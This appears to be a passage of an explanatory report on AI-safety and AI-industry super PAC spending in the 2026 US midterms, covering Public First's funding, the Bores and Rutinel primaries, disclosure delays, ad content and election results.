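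There is no public evidence that anyone in effective altruism gives Public First instructions. It is not obvious who would give them, since the movement has no membership list and no leaders who could commit it to a candidate. Weiss-Blatt's map of groups concerned with AI risk covers hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs, but she calls the movement "top down" because a few donors pay for so much of it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Adelstein is hardly neutral, since he later appeared on a podcast to urge people to vote for Bores. Shapira billed the podcast as an emergency episode in *Manhattan residents need to VOTE Alex Bores for Congress next week*.

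Weiss-Blatt has a point about dependence. Organisations that get most of their money from a few people tend to learn what those people like, even if nobody gives an order. Whether this applies to Public First again depends on who its anonymous donors are.

The founders' histories don't suggest that they came out of effective altruism. Before he took up AI policy, Carson ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses and worked in weapons intelligence for the Navy in Iraq, according to Mollenkamp. He shares the movement's worry that people could lose control of AI, but he gives at least as much attention to children and jobs. Neither he nor Stewart appears to have responded publicly to the effective-altruist charge.

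People who share Public First's aims also complain that it does not listen to them. One commenter under Transformer's April article accused it of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against moderate Republicans, and of driving away allies on the left by spending in contentious Democratic primaries. One comment proves little, but it does not fit well with the idea of a movement acting in unison.

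### Whether the source of the money discredits the policies

Who paid to promote a rule requiring AI companies to report safety incidents doesn't by itself make the rule a good or bad idea. Adelstein made a similar point to Roytburg, saying that the danger is either real or not, and that some rich people's belief in it is no argument against it. Open Philanthropy gave her a softer reply. It said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but posed "unprecedented risks", a view it attributed to leaders across the political spectrum.

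Sacks argued instead that the public would not want these policies if donors had not frightened it. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticise technology, so the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of Open Philanthropy's grants.

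Americans' worries about AI also count against him. If effective altruists had spent $1 billion teaching the public to fear extinction, that fear would probably be widespread, but people seem to worry more about other things. Adelstein noted that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Michigan Public describes growing discomfort over jobs and energy bills. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

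It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that donors who care mostly about extinction could be using more popular worries to elect people who will then act on the donors' priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the focus on speculative dangers would lead to policies "fundamentally inappropriate" for the harms AI already causes. Her objection is to the policies, so it would stand even if every donor were known and blameless. Public First's questionnaire for candidates partly addresses this, since it covers children and workers as well as national security. Voters still have a reason to want to know who is paying, because it would help them predict which of those subjects the group will press hardest once its candidates are in office.

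### The rival charge that Anthropic is buying favourable rules

Many critics of Public First see an ordinary corporate campaign and have no interest in effective altruism. Citation Needed, technology writer Molly White's tracker, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026), from the news site Sludge, describes Anthropic as leading one faction in a debate within the industry. The *New York Times*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, called the contest "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center treats both companies as part of an industry that it says is drowning out everyone else.

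The economic argument is that safety rules cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Raji applied it to licensing, which she said would entrench existing monopolies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups. Both can be right, because a small firm with a modest model would escape such rules, while one trying to catch up with Anthropic would face them just as it became a serious competitor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that critics accuse the company of wanting regulation for this reason.

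Anthropic's main defence is that its gifts cannot be used to influence elections. Fortune ran the report by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) under the headline *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, which went on to say that Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue him. If the restriction held, the claim about Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic also says it wants rules that would bind itself. These would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent evaluation and give governments a way to block the release of a dangerous one. In 2023 Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

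Anthropic differs from a typical lobbyist in asking for the power to stop its own products, but some of what it wants would clearly help its business. In the July announcement, for example, it called for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. There may be good security reasons to stop this, and Anthropic would also lose fewer customers to imitators.

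Staff donations are harder to explain as company money. Unlike Anthropic's employees, OpenAI's have no financial interest in Anthropic's success, yet Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found OpenAI workers siding with Anthropic in their political giving. Concern about AI is a more natural explanation than commercial advantage.

Vlasto's statement to The Verge combined the two charges, as others have done. Bull Moose Project describes effective-altruist groups as "backed by Anthropic", whereas Politico had described money going the other way, from Moskovitz into Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that the company's allies back groups that warn about AI. The charges overlap because some of the same people are involved, so critics can describe a gift from Leike as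 either effective-altruist money or Anthropic money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer valued at up to $37.8 billion, so the company's success could eventually fund much philanthropy that effective altruists would support.

The two charges still imply different things about what Public First will do. It should support strict rules that hurt Anthropic if it serves the movement, but not if it serves the company. Many people who worry about AI risk distrust Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic let people believe it would not push AI capabilities forward and then did so. In *Mikhail Samin’s Shortform*, Samin accuses the company of lobbying against regulation and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a California safety bill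 from 2024. The dispute over that bill would have been a good test of whether Public First serves the movement or Anthropic, but the network did not exist yet.

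## How was the money spent, and could voters see who was paying?

Public First spent close to half of what its super PACs had raised by September on one House primary in New York, and its candidate lost. Voters there could find out which committee had bought an ad, but usually not whose money had paid for it. Voters in a Colorado primary a week later could not have known that Public First was involved. In November, the Democrats it backed did well and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, but so did Republicans generally, so it is hard to tell what the money achieved.

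### The New York primary

Alex Bores was one of several Democrats running in June 2026 to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had worked for the data company Palantir before serving two terms in the state assembly, where he co-sponsored the RAISE Act. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, the act requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework every year and to disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. Bores and his co-sponsor in the state Senate wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but the final law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

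In November 2025, before the governor had signed the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores. Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with his campaign, said the group wanted to show members of Congress that trying to regulate AI would destroy them politically. The group denied opposing regulation and said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. The dates don't support the claim about who started it, since Leading the Future made its announcement three months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action.

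In March, when the two networks had spent only $2.55 million on the race, each gave Transformer a poll and said it showed that its ads were working. Only Public First's poll showed Bores leading, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By early June, Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent $4.17 million against Bores, and groups supporting him had spent $5.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Of the $5.5 million, $3 million came from Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and $1.9 million came from You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Dream NYC, a smaller group funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, had spent about $580,000. In the final week, Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers,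 was also buying ads for Bores, including a $110,000 purchase that Citation Needed lists for 18 June.

With so many groups involved, news outlets counted different ones and published very different totals. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted all the super PACs that favour AI safety. Sledge counted only the two rival networks, and WYSU (2026), a public radio station, counted groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

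| Total | Whose spending it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Public First for Bores, shortly before the vote | The New Republic |
| $19 million | All pro-safety super PACs for Bores | Rogelberg |
| $21 million | Five super PACs for Bores, as counted by Leading the Future | The New Republic |
| $21.3 million | Public First for Bores and Leading the Future against him | Sledge |
| More than $23 million | Groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, for and against | WYSU |
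| $27 million | The $19 million for Bores plus Leading the Future's $8 million against | Rogelberg |

WYSU's $21 million covers only money for Bores, while Sledge's $21.3 million covers both sides. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million, which leaves $13.2 million for Public First in Sledge's total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million, which fits WYSU's total better. Neither Sledge nor Stan explains the difference. On either figure, Public First outspent its rival by more than 60 percent, and the Bores race accounted for about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

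Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but no AI group had spent heavily to elect him. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores. At most, Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, and the seat still went to a supporter of the RAISE Act.

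Allies of both sides have since argued about what the money did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is possible, but Calvin's group wants AI regulated, and his account leaves out the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf, which would have made him better known even without a backlash. Lasher had other advantages, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and a lead in a mid-May poll.

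Carson said he would welcome another fight like this one because it had made AI safety a more prominent issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed such arguments as spin in an article on Encode AI's website. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation but could not.

Voters had only partial information about who was behind the ads when they voted. Super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two, but they report their donors on a slower schedule. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for 10 June shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC paid a California firm about $422,000 for television and digital ads supporting Bores, but not who gave the PAC the money. A week before the vote, Hell Gate's *Here Comes the Super PAC Tsunami* (2026) warned New Yorkers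 that they would find out who had funded the super PACs only afterwards. The gifts that AI company employees made to Public First PAC in June probably became public only after the vote, and even the later reports don't name the nonprofit's donors.

### The Colorado primary

In Colorado's 8th district, the reporting delay hid Public First's own role in funding ads. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Latino Victory Fund then spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel and $1 million on ads against his Democratic opponent, Shannon Bird. Neither group announced the arrangement before Rutinel won at the end of June. Transformer revealed it the next day in *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, which noted that Latino Victory Fund did not have to report the payment until July.

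Rutinel was an obvious candidate for Public First to support because he had sponsored Colorado's AI Act, since repealed and replaced, and a bill to protect whistleblowers at the leading AI companies. But Latino Victory Fund's online ads were about immigration, prescription drug prices and voting rights, and don't appear to have focused on his AI bills. One attacked Bird over a vote on police cooperation with federal immigration officers. Neither the name on the ads nor their subject matter gave voters a reason to suspect that an AI group was involved.

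Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told Transformer that PACs relatively rarely route money through another PAC that has its own electoral history. She compared the practice to "pop-up" PACs, which are set up shortly before an election so that their donors' names come out too late to matter. Ports was commenting on the method without knowing which groups were involved. The practice is legal. Transformer cited a recent case in Illinois, where a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC put $5.3 million through two PACs and disclosed it only after the primary.

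Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the $2 million gift. He said that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen which ads to run. He expected the fund to report the money in its next filing. His statement is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that Public First wrote the ads, but it does not explain why the group kept quiet about the gift until after the vote.

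Secrecy may not have been the only motive. About 40 percent of the district's residents are Latino, and a Latino organisation could probably campaign there more effectively than an AI group. The organisation had also endorsed Rutinel the previous October, well before its ads ran. But the Democrats' main super PAC for House races had discouraged AI groups from spending in the district, which gave Public First a reason to avoid attention. Public First could have used another PAC openly, as it did when it supported Scott Wiener in California through a PAC funded by technology investors. That support became public well before election day.

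Larsen's group spent another $976,000 on Rutinel under its own name. Rutinel had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December, so he might well have won without either group's money.

### What the ads talked about

For Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that ads from both Leading the Future and Public First often did not mention AI. Koltai also found that both networks changed their position on Trump to suit the voters they wanted to reach. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's Republican arm ran ads for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm ran ads for Colin Allred, and the two sets of ads took opposite positions on Trump. None of these ads mentions AI.

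The sponsors' names, "Defending Our Values", "Jobs and Democracy" and "American Mission", didn't suggest a link to AI either. Someone in Texas who saw ads from both of Public First's arms would have had to look up their filings to learn that the same nonprofit was funding them.

The networks had a practical reason to talk about issues other than AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, even though it had risen faster than any other. Kovacevich thinks the ads are also partly a signal to other politicians, as Fairshake's were. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the spending would affect how members of Congress vote.

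If that is the purpose, an ad about drug prices can serve it as well as an ad about AI. But leaving AI out is more awkward for Public First than for its rival, because Carson argues that voters overwhelmingly want AI safeguards, and a group that believed this would have good reason to mention them. Public First did so in some ads, such as the one praising Josh Gottheimer, but evidently not where it thought another subject would win more votes.

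### The results in November

Public First said after the election that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress had won, and called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

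Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups that spend on AI politics, lists the most notable results for each network:

| Candidates backed | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
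| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

Singer and Moskowitz were running for the same seat, so the networks backed opposing candidates there, and Leading the Future's won.

Party explains most of Public First's record. Chow (2026) reported in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Someone who knew only the parties of Public First's nine candidates in the table could have predicted eight of the results. The exception, Ricketts, was a sitting senator, and the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

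Win counts can also mislead because a super PAC chooses its races. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC, and so had all of Public First's except Bores. Many of them would have won anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its money had gone to losing candidates. Sherrod Brown, whom it had helped to unseat in 2024, returned to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

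Nobody appears to have compared the candidates who received the money with similar candidates who did not, which would be necessary to show that it changed votes. Polls don't settle the question either. In one, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) concluded in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have an incentive to claim a larger effect.

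### The $63 million

Public First also said it had spent more than $63 million, far more than election filings show. As of 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed $18.49 million in campaign spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest of the three super PACs. On 6 November, the tracker's total for every pro-safety super PAC, including groups unconnected to Public First, was $44.4 million.

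Public First's super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September. Unless they received much more in the last weeks, the network must have spent over $30 million of the $63 million outside the super PACs. Most of that was probably the nonprofit's own spending on public education, issue ads, polling and staff, which does not appear in the FEC filings. Anthropic's restricted gifts could have paid for such work.

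Some smaller items would widen the gap. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says its figures come from FEC filings, which cover federal elections, so they would omit any help for candidates for governor or attorney general. The $2 million for Latino Victory Fund appears as that group's ad spending, not Public First's. Super PACs also have costs besides ads. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had already paid out $20.07 million, about $1.6 million more than its campaign spending had reached two months later.

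The $63 million is therefore probably a total for everything the network did, and nobody outside the network can check it yet. It isn't comparable to the $27.9 million in campaign spending that the tracker shows for the pro-industry side, because the $27.9 million leaves out whatever Leading the Future's own nonprofit spent.

### Criticism from people who want AI regulated

Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher who favours AI safety, criticised Public First over the cost of the Bores race. The objection is serious because of the sums. If all of Public First's $13 million to $15 million for Bores went through Jobs and Democracy PAC, only about $3 million to $5 million of the PAC's reported campaign spending was left for all the other Democrats it supported. In addition, the main alternative to Bores was a co-sponsor of the same law.

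The best reply is that Public First was trying to do more than win the seat. Its Democratic arm said before the vote that candidates who champion AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Other politicians would have been less likely to believe that promise if the group had abandoned the first prominent candidate the industry attacked. That is a good reason to enter the race, but it hardly shows that the promise needed $15 million to be credible.

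Others, such as the commenter who complained in April about "MAGA conservatives", object to the Republicans Public First supported. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi for *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were "on the other side of the majority of Americans on AI", and that Democrats should take up the issue boldly. Her group attacks candidates who side with the industry, and all five of its targets in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, so these results are not much better evidence than Public First's own record. Some Democrats complain that by attacking members of their party, Guardrails Alliance could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

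The case for supporting both parties is that a bill on AI will need 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future made this point to Curi in its own defence, but it applies equally to Public First. Some Republicans have also taken political risks over AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, won a state Senate race after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. The bipartisan argument is much stronger for candidates with a record like his than for those whose only known commitment is an answer to a questionnaire.

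Donors mostly defend the spending as a way to match the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future raise money. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money shaped what most candidates were willing to say about regulation. He has given to candidates in both parties for this reason.

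Matching the industry's spending does not explain very well how much pro-safety groups spent. In New York, they spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and nationally they had spent $44.4 million by early November, compared with $27.9 million for pro-industry groups. But donors had to decide in the spring and summer, before they could know how much the industry would spend. A July snapshot from Citation Needed showed that Leading the Future still had $51.2 million available. Curi reports that Leading the Future then spent less than its opponents had expected, and it finished the election with more than $20 million in the bank.
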